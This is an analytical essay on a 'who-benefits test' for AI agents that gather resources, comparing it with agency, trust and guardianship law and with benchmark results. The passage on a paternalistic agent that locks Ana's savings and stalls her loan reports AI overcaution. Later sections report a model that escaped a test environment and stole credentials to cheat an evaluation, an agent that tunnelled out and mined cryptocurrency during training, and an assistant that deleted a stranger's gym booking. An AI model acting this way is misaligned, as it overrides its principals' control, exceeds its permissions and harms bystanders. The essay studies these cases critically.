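# The who-benefits test and paternalistic control by AI agents

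## What is the who-benefits test meant to tell apart?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. The person it acts for is its *principal*, a term from agency law. Where the agent is an AI assistant, the principal is the user. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) starts from the common-law definition of agency, which has two conditions, and an agent can meet one without the other. The agent must act on the principal's behalf, with power to change the principal's legal position, and it must be subject to the principal's right of control.

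Agents with some latitude tend to gather money, accounts, access or information before anyone asks for them, because a later step may need them. A good assistant does this, and so does an agent that is building up a position of its own. The who-benefits test is meant to tell the two apart by looking at who gains. It treats the acquisitions as harmless preparation if they serve the principal, are held in the principal's name and can be handed over on request.

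"Who-benefits test" is a label for several related criteria, not the name of an established protocol. The criteria appear separately, for instance in the legal duty of loyalty and in the AI researcher Paul Christiano's wish for AI that helps him acquire resources and stay in effective control of them.

The test has to handle cases like Ana's. She has 100,000 in savings and asks an agent to keep her household bills paid, without saying how. Over the first few weeks, the agent opens accounts in her name, stores her passwords for the bank and the utility companies, moves 12,000 into a reserve (six months of bills, at 2,000 a month) and negotiates with her electricity and internet suppliers. She did not ask for any of this, though a careful human assistant might have done all of it.

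### Why a helpful agent and a power-seeking one start alike

Power-seeking means gaining or keeping more ability to shape outcomes than the assigned task needs. It is a concern even in agents with ordinary goals because of *instrumental convergence*, the claim that the same means are useful for very different final goals.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, starts with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. More computing power would help it run its search, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so the robot has reason to acquire both. It also has reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged. Nobody designed greed or self-preservation into the robot. Omohundro calls these sub-goals drives, tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them.

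The reasoning about chess also applies to Ana's bills. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point about an AI system that runs a company's supply chain. The system need not "want" power in any human sense to keep its options open and gather resources, because these are effective ways to run a supply chain. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists forms that power-seeking might take, including access to financial resources, unauthorised sources of information and greater human reliance on the system. His main argument concerns systems whose objectives have something wrong with them, but he adds in a footnote that systems with unproblematic objectives also have incentives to seek forms of power. The footnote matters more than the main argument for the who-benefits test, because it means that an observer can't learn much about an agent's goals just from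 seeing it acquire things.

Some experimental evidence supports the mechanism. Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment that trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek, rewarding the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned strategies that depended on getting hold of movable blocks and ramps, which had no value in themselves. He cautions that the environment was very simple and that the trainers were not trying to discourage the behaviour.

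*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives the claim a mathematical form. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each strategy it could follow yields a *lottery*, a probability distribution over those outcomes. In the simplest sense, position A gives the agent more power than position B if every lottery available from B is also available from A, along with at least one more. To represent knowing nothing about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utilities at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance and excludes no pattern of preferences. Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely to choose A than B, because the extra lotteries are better for some goals and having them is worse for none, since the agent can leave them alone.

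Information fits this pattern, at least when it is free. An agent that learns something can always act as if it had not, so learning never shrinks the set. Money comes close to a stronger pattern, in which L(A) extends beyond L(B) in every direction. In that case, an agent with any preferences among the outcomes will choose A with probability 1, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get A. Ana's reserve roughly fits this stronger pattern. With 12,000 available, the agent can do whatever it could do before and can also get through a month in which her salary arrives late. The money would be just as useful to an agent with a different plan for it.

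Tarsney acknowledges that the result has limits. Most real choices remove some options while adding others, so one set of options seldom contains the other. He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. A second lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12. Which position is more powerful depends on the agent's goal. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster does better in the first position, where it is certain to succeed, than in the second, where its chance is 11/12. An agent that only wants one prize does better in the second, where its chance is 1/4 rather than 1/9.

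In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects at a different point, arguing that a thing can be worth having without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow with his projects, but he won't try to become one, given the time it would take. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk. When Gallow models an agent with randomly selected desires, he finds some biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving its own desires and making choices that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards acquiring resources as such.

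This objection is good for the milk errand but weak for Ana's bills, because her task has no end date and an agent can open an account in minutes. As Carlsmith notes, most people will not devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most will cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A reserve also leaves less to chance, and Gallow himself finds a bias towards choices that do so. Instrumental convergence therefore probably holds best for the acquisitions at issue, which are easy, made early and meant for an open-ended job.

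The acquisitions alone are therefore poor evidence of whether an agent is faithful or pursuing its own ends. An observation helps decide between two hypotheses only to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose 90 in 100 faithful agents would build a reserve for Ana, and 95 in 100 agents pursuing their own ends would do so too. Seeing the reserve then multiplies the odds that her agent is pursuing its own ends by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which is too little to justify dismissing the agent.

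### The three marks

The test therefore uses three features of an acquisition that should differ between faithful and self-serving agents. The first is *benefit*, or who gains from the asset. An agent with ends of its own must eventually spend money on them, and it can't do that with money that only pays Ana's electricity bill. The second is *title*, which means being the recorded owner or account holder. If the bank's records name Ana, the bank, the tax office and a court will all start by assuming that the money is hers. The third is *transferability*, or whether Ana can take over the asset on request, and how easily. An agent that wants to keep an asset has little reason to make it easy to hand over.

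These marks can help tell faithful agents from self-serving ones even when the acquisition alone does not. If 99 in 100 faithful agents would put the reserve in Ana's name, but only half of self-serving ones would (again, invented figures), then finding her name on the account roughly doubles the odds that the agent is faithful. Self-serving agents that expect someone to check would use her name more often, which would make it weaker evidence.

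Ana's agent does well on most counts.

| What the agent did | Benefit | Title | Transferability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened accounts | Bills go out on time | Ana | She can take over at the bank |
| Stored her passwords | It can pay without asking her each time | The logins are Ana's; the stored copy sits with the agent | She can have the list, but the agent's copy works until she changes every password |
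| Built a reserve of 12,000 | Covers a bad month | Ana | Immediate, unless the account requires notice |
| Negotiated with suppliers | Lower prices | Ana is the customer | The contracts pass to her; the history of the talks may not |

The test is easy to apply to the accounts and the reserve, because each has one owner and can change hands. It is harder to apply to passwords, because handing over a copy of a secret does not remove the original, and the copy is a danger even if the agent is entirely loyal. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes in a brief on loyalty in AI agents that an agent linking several personal services could inadvertently expose payment credentials and appointment histories that no single app could have reached. With the suppliers, part of what the agent has gained is a working relationship. It knows what each company conceded and when the discount runs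 out, and no register of title records who owns that relationship.

Researchers who measure power-seeking may instead judge an agent by whether it took more than the task required. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven frontier models in charge of a simulated Linux machine. For each task, they defined the minimum resources and permissions needed and counted what a model took beyond that. In one task, the model has to create a user with read-only access to the system logs, and the warning sign is that it also grants itself unrestricted administrator rights. Azarm and colleagues point out that power-seeking in this sense requires no bad intent, because an agent may take too much while convinced that it is serving its assigned goal. They ran 2,800 tasks and estimated power-seeking rates between 0 and about 5 percent per model, after correcting for errors by the AI judges that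 graded the transcripts. These rates are reassuring about maintenance jobs of at most 25 turns each, but they are little evidence of how an agent would behave over a year in charge of someone's money.

The two criteria can lead to opposite verdicts. In another task, the model must find and stop the process using the most processor time. If it also installs a script to log every later administrator command, it has exceeded the task, and the benchmark counts this against it. Yet the log could pass all three marks, because it sits on the owner's machine, might well be useful to the owner, and can be taken over or deleted by them. The excess criterion is also hard to apply because "what the task needs" is often vague. Ana, for example, never said whether keeping the bills paid needs six months of reserve or one. The AI judges in *SysAdmin* at first flagged too much, and Azarm and colleagues had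 to revise the judges' instructions.

### Good aims and retained control

Ana might use the test to find out what her agent is aiming at, and in particular whether it is working for her or for itself. Or she might use it to find out whether she is still safe and in charge of her affairs. The marks are relevant to both questions, but not equally, and a good answer to the first doesn't answer the second.

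Suppose Ana decides to lend 40,000 to her brother, who is opening a restaurant. The agent predicts that she will lose the money, and it may well be right. It has already moved most of her savings into an account that requires 90 days' notice, because the interest was better, and changed the bank password, because the old one was weak. It tells her that the transfer will have to wait, and when the notice period ends, it finds another reason to delay. All the money is still Ana's. The agent stands to gain nothing, and it sincerely wants her to do well.

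This agent's record is excellent evidence that it aims to benefit Ana, even with the refusal, since a self-serving agent would hardly go to this trouble to keep money in her account. But the record is almost no evidence that Ana decides what happens to her savings. This is a *paternalistic agent*, one that aims at the user's welfare as the agent judges it and takes control from the user to secure it. Checking who benefits and who holds title to the money can't distinguish it from an agent that leaves such decisions to Ana. Both would put the reserve in her name equally often, so finding her name there doesn't change the odds between them.

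Transferability is closer to the question of control, and the agent does fail on it in the end. But until Ana asked for the 40,000, that judgment relied on an untested prediction of how the agent would respond.

An agent can also have bad aims without taking control from its user. If Ana's agent skims 10 a month into its own account, it fails on benefit and title. She loses a little money, but she is still in charge if she can see every transaction and dismiss the agent in a minute.

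Tarsney uses an example to illustrate why the loss of control can stay hidden for so long. Some friends ordering a pizza together all like mushrooms and green peppers, and all are so meek that they would go along with anything else one of them proposed. Each of them then has absolute power over the order, and nobody's power comes at another's expense. That stops being true when they want different things and will not defer to one another. While Ana and her agent agreed that the electricity bill should go out on the first of the month, they were in the same position as the friends, except that only Ana was willing to give way. An inspection of the accounts in those months would have found nothing wrong.

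## What does the law ask of someone who holds assets for another?

Over centuries of cases about people who look after others' property, courts have come to treat benefit, title and control as separate. A trustee owns assets but may spend them only on someone else. A guardian decides how to spend assets that belong to the person under their care, called a ward, who has no say. These separations exist even when the trustee or guardian is honest.

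### What an agent owes its principal

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the agency. A restatement summarizes judge-made law. It does not bind courts, but American judges rely on it heavily.

The ban on unapproved profit goes further than the benefit mark. An agent may not use its position to take a material benefit from a third party without the principal's approval. In *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, DeMott explains that an agent who takes a bribe is liable even if the principal can't show any harm and the agent expected none. In one case she cites, a client hired a firm to find a business partner, and the partner paid the firm for the referral under a side deal. If Ana's agent finds her a cheaper electricity contract but takes a commission from the supplier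 without her approval, the agent is in breach even though she is better off.

Ana could approve the commission, but her consent would count only if the agent dealt fairly with her and disclosed every fact it knew, or should have known, that would reasonably affect her judgment. She would also have to consent to a specific transaction, or to a specified type of transaction that she could expect in the ordinary course of the agency. Telling the agent to do whatever it thinks best would not be enough.

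The rules on property correspond to the title mark. According to DeMott, an agent may not mix the principal's property with anyone else's or deal with it so that it looks like the agent's own, and must account for money received and paid out. Some states put similar duties into statute. Florida, for example, requires the agent to keep a record of all receipts, disbursements and transactions made for the principal. An agent also may not use or pass on the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's, and this duty continues after the agency ends. It would cover the copies of Ana's passwords after she dismissed her agent, but it restricts only what the agent does with the copies, and the agent would still have them.

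A paternalistic agent could satisfy all of these rules. It takes no commission, keeps perfect books and leaves every account in Ana's name. But it could still breach the duty to comply with the principal's lawful instructions. DeMott illustrates this duty with a case against Yahoo, in which the court held that the chief executive may have breached her duty by failing to follow the board's directives when hiring a second-in-command. The duty applies even when the instruction is unwise. If Ana tells her agent to send 40,000 to her brother, an agent bound by this duty must send it, even if it has good reason to expect the restaurant to fail.

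DeMott describes loyalty as the benchmark for interpreting an agent's instructions, so an agent that receives an ambiguous order should ask what would serve the principal. But an agent can't use interpretation to get around a clear order. If it disagrees strongly enough, it can warn the principal and resign, since either side may end the relationship, but it can't stay on and refuse to act.

The principal's power to dismiss the agent is unusually strong. Under the American Law Institute's text, revocation takes effect as soon as the agent has notice of it, whatever the two had agreed beforehand. DeMott adds that this holds even when revocation breaches a contract. The law therefore protects principals who change their minds, even if they had promised not to revoke. Exceptions include a power given to a lender as security for a debt.

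An agent's *apparent authority* can survive dismissal. An agent has this authority when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent may act for the principal. If Ana sacks her agent on Monday and her internet supplier doesn't know, a contract the agent signs with the supplier on Tuesday may still bind her.

The parties can also agree to place some decisions outside the agency. DeMott gives the example of an art auction house, which is the seller's agent but may consult experts over the seller's explicit objections if the consignment agreement allows it. The agreement also lets the house cancel a sale if it believes in good faith that the buyer may have a claim against it, for instance because the catalogue named the wrong artist. In both cases the house is exercising its own contractual rights, and it may do so even to the seller's detriment.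 A principal's control therefore depends on the contract as well as the general law.

### Trusts and the right to demand the property

A trust divides ownership in two. The trustee has *legal ownership*, which means the trustee is named on the register and can sell or invest the assets. The beneficiary has *beneficial ownership*, the right to have the assets used for his or her good. In a bare trust, the simplest kind, the trustee has no duties beyond holding the property, and the beneficiary can call for it at any time. A bare trust fails the title mark completely because the property is in the trustee's name, even though the beneficiary is in charge.

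*Saunders v Vautier*, an English case of 1841, established that a competent adult who is solely entitled to trust property can end the trust and take the property. A testator had left stock to trustees, who were to let the dividends accumulate until the beneficiary, Daniel Vautier, turned 25 and then hand everything over. Vautier asked for it when he came of age at 21, and the court ordered the trustees to pay. Nobody else had an interest in the property, so the delay protected only Vautier, who did not want the protection. Several beneficiaries can also end a trust if they are all competent adults, are together entitled to all the property, and agree to end it.

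American courts ruled differently. In *Claflin v Claflin*, decided in Massachusetts in 1889, a father had left money in trust for his son, who was to receive 10,000 dollars at 21, another 10,000 at 25 and the balance at 30. The son collected the first payment and sued for the rest before he was 25. As in the English case, no one else had a claim to the money. The court refused because it saw no public policy reason to override the conditions the father had attached to his gift.

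Many American trusts go further with a *spendthrift* clause. It stops the beneficiary from selling or pledging future payments, and most creditors from seizing them before the beneficiary receives them. The beneficiary gets all the benefit but can't decide when to receive it. Parents use such clauses for children they expect to waste an inheritance.

The argument for *Claflin* rests on the giver's freedom to attach conditions to a gift. That freedom does not justify Ana's agent in locking her savings away and stalling. The agent treats her much as the trustees treated the Claflin son, but she earned the money herself, and the agent imposed the restriction. Even an American court would normally let someone dissolve a trust that she had set up with her own money for herself alone.

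### Guardianship

Agency law is designed for a principal who can supervise the agent. If the principal permanently loses the capacity to make a decision, the agent's authority to make it normally ends once the agent knows of the loss. A person can plan for this with a durable power of attorney, a written document that keeps the agent's authority in effect, or brings it into effect, when the principal loses capacity. If there is no such plan, or the plan fails, a court may appoint a guardian. Many American states call a guardian who manages money a conservator.

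Guardianship passes the who-benefits test, even though it is one of the most far-reaching losses of control that civil law imposes on adults. In most states, the ward still owns the house, the savings and the pension. The guardian must spend the money for the ward, keep records and report to the court. Someone who checked only who gains and who holds title would therefore find nothing to object to. Yet the ward can't withdraw the savings or sell the house, and under a full guardianship may also lose the right to decide where to live or which medical treatment to accept.

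| Arrangement | Who benefits | Who holds title | Can that person demand the assets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Principal | Usually the principal | Yes, at any time |
| Bare trust | Beneficiary | Trustee | Yes, at any time |
| Trust with binding conditions, as in *Claflin* | Beneficiary | Trustee | Only when the conditions allow |
| Guardianship | Ward | Usually the ward | No, unless a court restores the right |

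Transferability distinguishes guardianship as long as the test is whether the assets can go to the *ward* at the ward's request. A court can move a guardian's holdings to a new guardian, but that doesn't release them to the ward. Similarly, an AI agent might be able to export all of Ana's accounts to a rival service but refuse to release them to her.

Data on how guardianship works in practice are poor. A United States Senate committee put the number of adults under guardianship at about 1.3 million in 2018, with roughly 50 billion dollars in assets. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported that it had found hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and financial exploitation by guardians over two decades. In 20 closed cases that it examined in detail, guardians had stolen or improperly obtained 5.4 million dollars from 158 people, an average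 of about 34,000 dollars each. In 12 of those cases, the courts had failed to oversee the guardian after the appointment. The GAO chose the cases because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how common abuse is. In 2016 it concluded that the national extent of abuse was unknown because courts did not collect the data needed to measure it.

These figures cover harm that a check on benefit and title could in principle detect, such as theft by a guardian. They leave out wards who have an honest guardian but no longer need one. A ward can ask the court to restore some or all rights, but restoration appears to be rare, and no reliable national figure exists. Part of the difficulty is that the ward has to convince a judge that capacity has returned, or was never missing, and may have to do it with a lawyer whose fees come out of money the guardian controls. A ward who has not been allowed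 to manage money for years will also find it hard to show that they can.

Concern about such cases has led lawmakers to prefer *less restrictive alternatives*. For example, a court can limit a guardianship to certain decisions, or a benefits agency can send a person's benefits to a representative payee, who must use them for that person and has no power over their other assets. In the United States, a 2017 uniform act, which states may adopt, bars courts from appointing a guardian if a less restrictive arrangement would meet the person's needs.

 

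In *supported decision-making*, someone with a disability chooses supporters who gather information, explain the options and help to communicate the choice, but the person makes the whole decision. Texas became the first American state to recognise such agreements by statute in 2015. A supporter can still steer the person by choosing what to explain, but has no power to refuse what the person decides. As a supporter, Ana's agent would show her how often new restaurants fail, work out what losing 40,000 would do to her retirement, and then send the money if she still wanted to lend it.

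### Do these duties fit an AI agent?

In law, Ana's software is not her agent. Kleinberger's (2011) textbook treatment of agency excludes machines and computer programs, even when they serve as intermediaries. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted anonymously to a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that an AI system has no legal duty, even if it behaves dutifully, because it can't make agreements, hold property or lose a licence. The paper also argues that the system can't be a *subagent*, someone whom an agent appoints to do part of the work. A subagent must be personally liable and must put the principal's interests ahead of those of the agent who appointed it, and an AI system can do neither reliably. The paper concludes that the company providing the system would have to be the agent and take full responsibility for what the system does.

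Legal scholars who accept this still find the duties useful. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* treats them as a list of harms to avoid, which engineers can address by their own means. It argues that the law's usual ways of disciplining an agent will not work on software, because software can't consent to a relationship and does not fear a lawsuit. In other respects, software may be easier to govern than a person. A developer can require a program to report to its user and leave it little room to disobey, whereas a human agent under the same duty can keep quiet. The article finds that computer science's theory of agents lacks loyalty and conflicts of interest, and proposes making them part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

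Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, is less confident about oversight. He uses agency law and economics to identify much the same problems, including unequal information, discretionary authority and loyalty, but argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might fail with agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* replies that software offers better monitoring than is possible between humans. The two positions are partly about different things, since monitoring an agent's actions doesn't necessarily reveal its reasons. Ana's bank can record every transfer the agent makes, which is better than most people can do with a human assistant. The record would show that her savings went into an account with 90 days' notice, but not whether the agent chose it for the interest or for the delay.

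A more basic objection is that fiduciary duties address a problem AI agents do not have. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that agency law disciplines people who are tempted to profit at their principal's expense, while AI models lack self-preserving motives. If so, a ban on secret commissions is largely unnecessary for the software itself, though it may still matter for the provider behind it.

The objection is only partly convincing. Omohundro's chess robot illustrates that a system with no goal of enriching itself may still acquire money or resist being switched off because doing so helps with its task. Several of the duties also never depended on greed. An honest trustee must still hand over the property when a beneficiary with the right to it asks, and an agent must still follow lawful instructions and accept dismissal. Ana's paternalistic agent breaks these duties, and its lack of a profit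 motive is no reason to expect it to keep them.

The second concern in *Agents Aren't Agents* is that an AI agent's loyalty is divided by design. The companies that train the model, host it and build products on it all give it rules, in addition to the user's instructions. Undivided loyalty to the user would also be undesirable, because it would produce what the paper calls an "AI henchman", ready to carry out illegal or harmful orders. Agency law partly addresses this, because the duty of obedience covers only lawful instructions. An agent can therefore refuse to help with fraud, but it has no such ground for refusing Ana, because lending money to a brother is lawful.

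### Testing the duties

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) turned five fiduciary duties into events that a program can check. His benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has an AI agent negotiate for a simulated principal over matters such as refunds, hospital bills and the sale of used goods. Its 1,764 scenarios combine each of 252 situations with each of seven tactics used by the other side. Each negotiation lasts at most ten turns.

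The duties become checks on the record of the negotiation:

- Loyalty: the agent never accepts terms worse than the principal's limit.
- Obedience to authority: it asks before taking a step that needs approval.
- Confidentiality: it does not reveal the limit, sensitive facts or weaknesses in the principal's position.
- Candour: it makes no false factual claims on the principal's behalf.
- Diligence: it pursues available remedies when an institution stonewalls.

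The main score, *faithful success*, requires the right outcome and no breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. In a tenth of the scenarios, no acceptable deal exists, so the right outcome is to walk away.

The other side follows a fixed script, so the same moves always have the same consequences. If the agent reveals the principal's limit, the other side offers exactly that amount and holds to it. Liu measured the effect of this disclosure with a simple rule-based negotiator. It achieved faithful success in 92 percent of test scenarios and captured 0.70 of the available gain on average. When he added one sentence disclosing the limit, the gain fell to zero.

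The benchmark separates benefit from control, which suits the who-benefits test. Suppose Ana wants a refund from her internet supplier and tells her agent that it may accept 170 or more on its own, must refuse anything below 145, and must ask her about offers in between. An agent that accepts 160 without asking passes the loyalty check because the offer is above her minimum of 145, but it fails the authority check because the decision was hers to make.

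Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Faithful success ranged from 6 to 75 percent. In 15 of the 17, breaches of authority were more common than breaches of loyalty. The best performer, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, accepted terms below the limit in 1 percent of negotiations but breached its authority in 10 percent. Breaches of authority include sharing a protected document without permission and accepting a deal without asking, so some harm the principal. Still, the results suggest that a model can be much more reliable at getting acceptable terms for someone than at leaving decisions to that person.

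The principal tightened the limit partway through in 30 percent of the situations. Of the agreements that the models reached after such a change, 13 percent met only the old limit. Across all models, 48 percent of agreements involved a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality, so a deal is little evidence of how the agent reached it. Many of these breaches were disclosures. Models revealed the principal's limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations.

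Liu tried simple remedies on only one model, and they had limited effect. A checklist of fiduciary duties made no significant difference to faithful success. A guard in the code that blocked unauthorised commitments removed nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it could not stop the model from giving away secrets in its messages. The checklist result is a reason not to expect much from legal duties written into a prompt. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* proposes building the duties into alignment instead, which this result does not test.

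The error rates may not carry over to the strongest current systems, because Liu tested no model above 120 billion parameters and no leading commercial model, and switched extended reasoning off or set it low. The narrow range of duties is a more lasting limitation. None of the five covers keeping the principal's property separate, and no scenario has the principal dismiss the agent or ask for assets back. An agent could get a perfect score by bargaining well for Ana, keeping her secrets and asking before every deal, even if it then refused to release her savings.

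## Whose gain does the test detect, and whose does it miss?

To judge who benefits from an acquisition, an inspector has to list the parties who might gain or lose. Ana's list has to include herself, the agent, the *provider* (the company that builds or operates the agent and can profit from its work), and *bystanders* (people the agent does not work for but can affect). One transaction may be good for Ana and the provider but bad for a bystander, and the who-benefits test handles some combinations of gains and losses much better than others.

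### The agent itself

Benefit to an AI agent can be defined by behaviour alone. An acquisition benefits an agent if it increases what the agent can do beyond its task, for instance through more computing power, wider access or protection against shutdown. Such a definition is useful because a program can't own property in law or enjoy stolen money as a thief would, so it is not obvious what it could gain. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) treats other loaded words similarly. In that study, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents that had email accounts, file storage and unrestricted command-line access to their own virtual machines. In the paper, "believed" refers only to what an agent did and reported, and "values" means the tendencies that come from its training, the provider's constraints and the owner's instructions.

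A better score on a test can also count as a gain, since training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models escaped from a closed test environment, stole credentials and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. A check on money and accounts would have missed the better score that the models were seeking.

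A more familiar kind of gain appeared during the training of ROME, an open-source agent for programming and similar work. *Let It Flow* (2025), its developers' technical report, describes the case, which reached the press in March 2026. ROME was trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. A firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining and attempts to probe the internal network.

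The developers at first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When they compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records, the developers found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In one episode, it had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that starts inside a protected machine and lets an outside computer reach back in. It had also diverted graphics processors from training to mining. Nobody had prompted the agent to open tunnels or mine, and its tasks did not require it to.

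The developers call these "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools, but their account doesn't establish that the mining was a means to some further end, as money was for Omohundro's chess robot. They don't identify a wallet or a recipient of the coins, or describe a task in which coins would have raised ROME's score. The agent may simply have reproduced a routine from its training text, since people who break into cloud servers often open tunnels and install miners. The developers also don't report how often the mining happened. Their account is good evidence that an agent can divert valuable resources without instructions, but it does little to explain why.

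The who-benefits test would catch the mining only if someone applied it to how the agent used assets as well as to what it acquired. The developers already had use of the processors, and the mining did not change who owned them. The mining fails the test because it took computing time away from training and raised costs, but a list of accounts and their owners would not have revealed it. If Ana's agent ran a miner on her laptop, she would still own the laptop, and the only sign might be a larger electricity bill.

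### The provider

An agent can serve its user and its provider in the same transaction. Suppose Ana pays 600 a year for home insurance. Her agent finds two equally good policies, one at 420 that pays no commission and one at 480 that pays the agent's provider 70, and it chooses the second. Ana saves 120 a year compared with her old bill, but pays 60 more than she would have if her agent had no conflict of interest. The policy is in her name and she can cancel it, so the verdict depends on which comparison the inspector uses to judge benefit. The old bill is easier to use because Ana already has it, and by that comparison the agent passes the test.

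Agency law avoids this difficulty by prohibiting the unapproved commission, whether or not she loses by it. The who-benefits test has no such rule, so it could detect the 60 only with a record of the policies the agent rejected.

Genasci Smith and colleagues give a similar example, in which a travel agent reserves an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews. The traveller gets a room and may be happy with it. They doubt that disclosing the conflict would be enough. Users often can't see which options the agent passed over, and may lack the time or skill to judge the ones they do see. Each loss is likely to be small, so few users would sue over it even if they found out.

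A provider can gain from data as well as from commissions. An agent that orders groceries, moves medical appointments and reads bank statements collects information that its provider can use for advertising or product design. The agent can also combine facts from unrelated errands to infer things the user never disclosed, such as cognitive decline or financial distress. Copying this information takes nothing out of Ana's accounts, so a check on her assets would not detect it. Genasci Smith and colleagues would let companies use such data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to other uses. Agency law already puts a similar restriction on human agents.

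Amazon's shopping agents illustrate how both sides can gain. In April 2025 Amazon introduced Buy for Me, which buys products from other retailers' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026 it merged this into Alexa for Shopping, which draws on the shopper's purchase history, preferences and audio data. Shoppers get a wider choice with less effort. Amazon gets data on what they buy from its competitors and keeps them in its app. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs its own products against alternatives, or whether profit margins and advertising deals affect what it recommends. They do not measure whether the agent steers shoppers, so this is evidence of an incentive and of missing disclosure. To measure steering, researchers would need to send the agent the same requests with and without a commission at stake and compare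 its choices.

The provider can also gain from *lock-in*, the cost to a user of moving to a competitor. Suppose Ana has used her agent for three years, and replacing it would cost her 300 in time and missed savings, partly because she would lose what it had learned about her suppliers. The provider could then let its service get worse by almost 300 before she would gain by leaving. She would still be better off than with no agent, and everything would still be in her name. Transferability covers this if the inspector asks how much a move would cost Ana as well as whether she could make one.

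A provider doesn't need a commission to influence the agent. Shapira and colleagues note that the provider shapes the agent's behaviour through training and system-level constraints, which a user can't inspect as she might inspect a contract.

In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner circulated a discussion draft of a bill that would forbid an agent to benefit its provider "to the detriment of the user". The wording leaves open whether Ana's 480 policy would be allowed. It would be if "detriment" means being worse off than before, but not if it means being worse off than with a disinterested agent.

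### A stranger on the waiting list

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man, named only as Andrew, who had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes for him. He was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its own. The assistant found that it could book him into classes several weeks further ahead than the gym allowed, according to the passage of the ABC report quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026). Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* puts the difference at months.

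Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the assistant could move him to the top. It removed the person in first place, describing this as a test of what it could do, and told him he had moved from fourth to third. Andrew asked it to undo the change. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the assistant apologised but said that it could not put the person back and that they would have to rejoin at the end of the list.

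The story is open to doubt. IBTimes UK reports that Andrew took the first place himself, which contradicts the assistant's message as ABC quoted it. Some readers of Schneier's blog distrusted the account because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products and so had a financial interest in making AI look capable. Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), issued a warning about the incident, but it relied on the ABC report and did not claim to have verified it.

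If the account is accurate, the early bookings and the better place on the list that the assistant obtained pass all three marks. They went to Andrew, they were in his name, and he could give them up whenever he liked. The test does not cover the person who bore the loss.

Moving one person up a waiting list always sets someone else back. If ten people were waiting, sending the first to the back would move that person down nine places and each of the other nine up one. Andrew would get a ninth of the gain, and eight strangers who had asked for nothing would share the rest. The early bookings have a similar effect whenever the class fills up, because a place Andrew takes before booking opens is no longer available to members who follow the rules.

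Andrew also may not have benefited in the sense that matters to him. He wanted a better place, but not in this way, since he asked the assistant to reverse what it had done. ASD classes the incident as *specification gaming*, in which a system achieves the stated objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. An inspector would miss this conflict by judging benefit from Andrew's place on the list, but would discover it by asking him.

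The displaced gym member is in a weak position to object. IBTimes UK found nothing to suggest that anyone had told them why their place disappeared. It also identified three Australian criminal offences that cover unauthorised access or changes to data, but each requires proof that the accused knew the act was unauthorised. That would be hard to prove against someone who had only asked for a place in a class.

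### How often does help for one person cost another?

One disputed anecdote can't show how common such losses are. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied them in a set of small simulated grid worlds called Disempower-Grid.

They needed to measure the bystander's loss without knowing what the bystander wanted, so they used *empowerment*, which measures how much a person's actions determine what happens to them. Formally, it is the mutual information between the person's actions and the state of the world some steps later, or how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that state. Suppose someone in an open space is equally likely to step in any of four directions, and each step leads to a different square. Knowing the step identifies which of four equally likely squares they end up on, so their empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If boxes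 block them on every side, every attempted step leaves them in place, and their empowerment is 0.

The measure depends on the person's *own* actions. If the bystander still ends up in many different places, but only because others move them there, their empowerment is low. A measure based only on which places remained reachable would not distinguish this case from one where the bystander gets there through their own actions.

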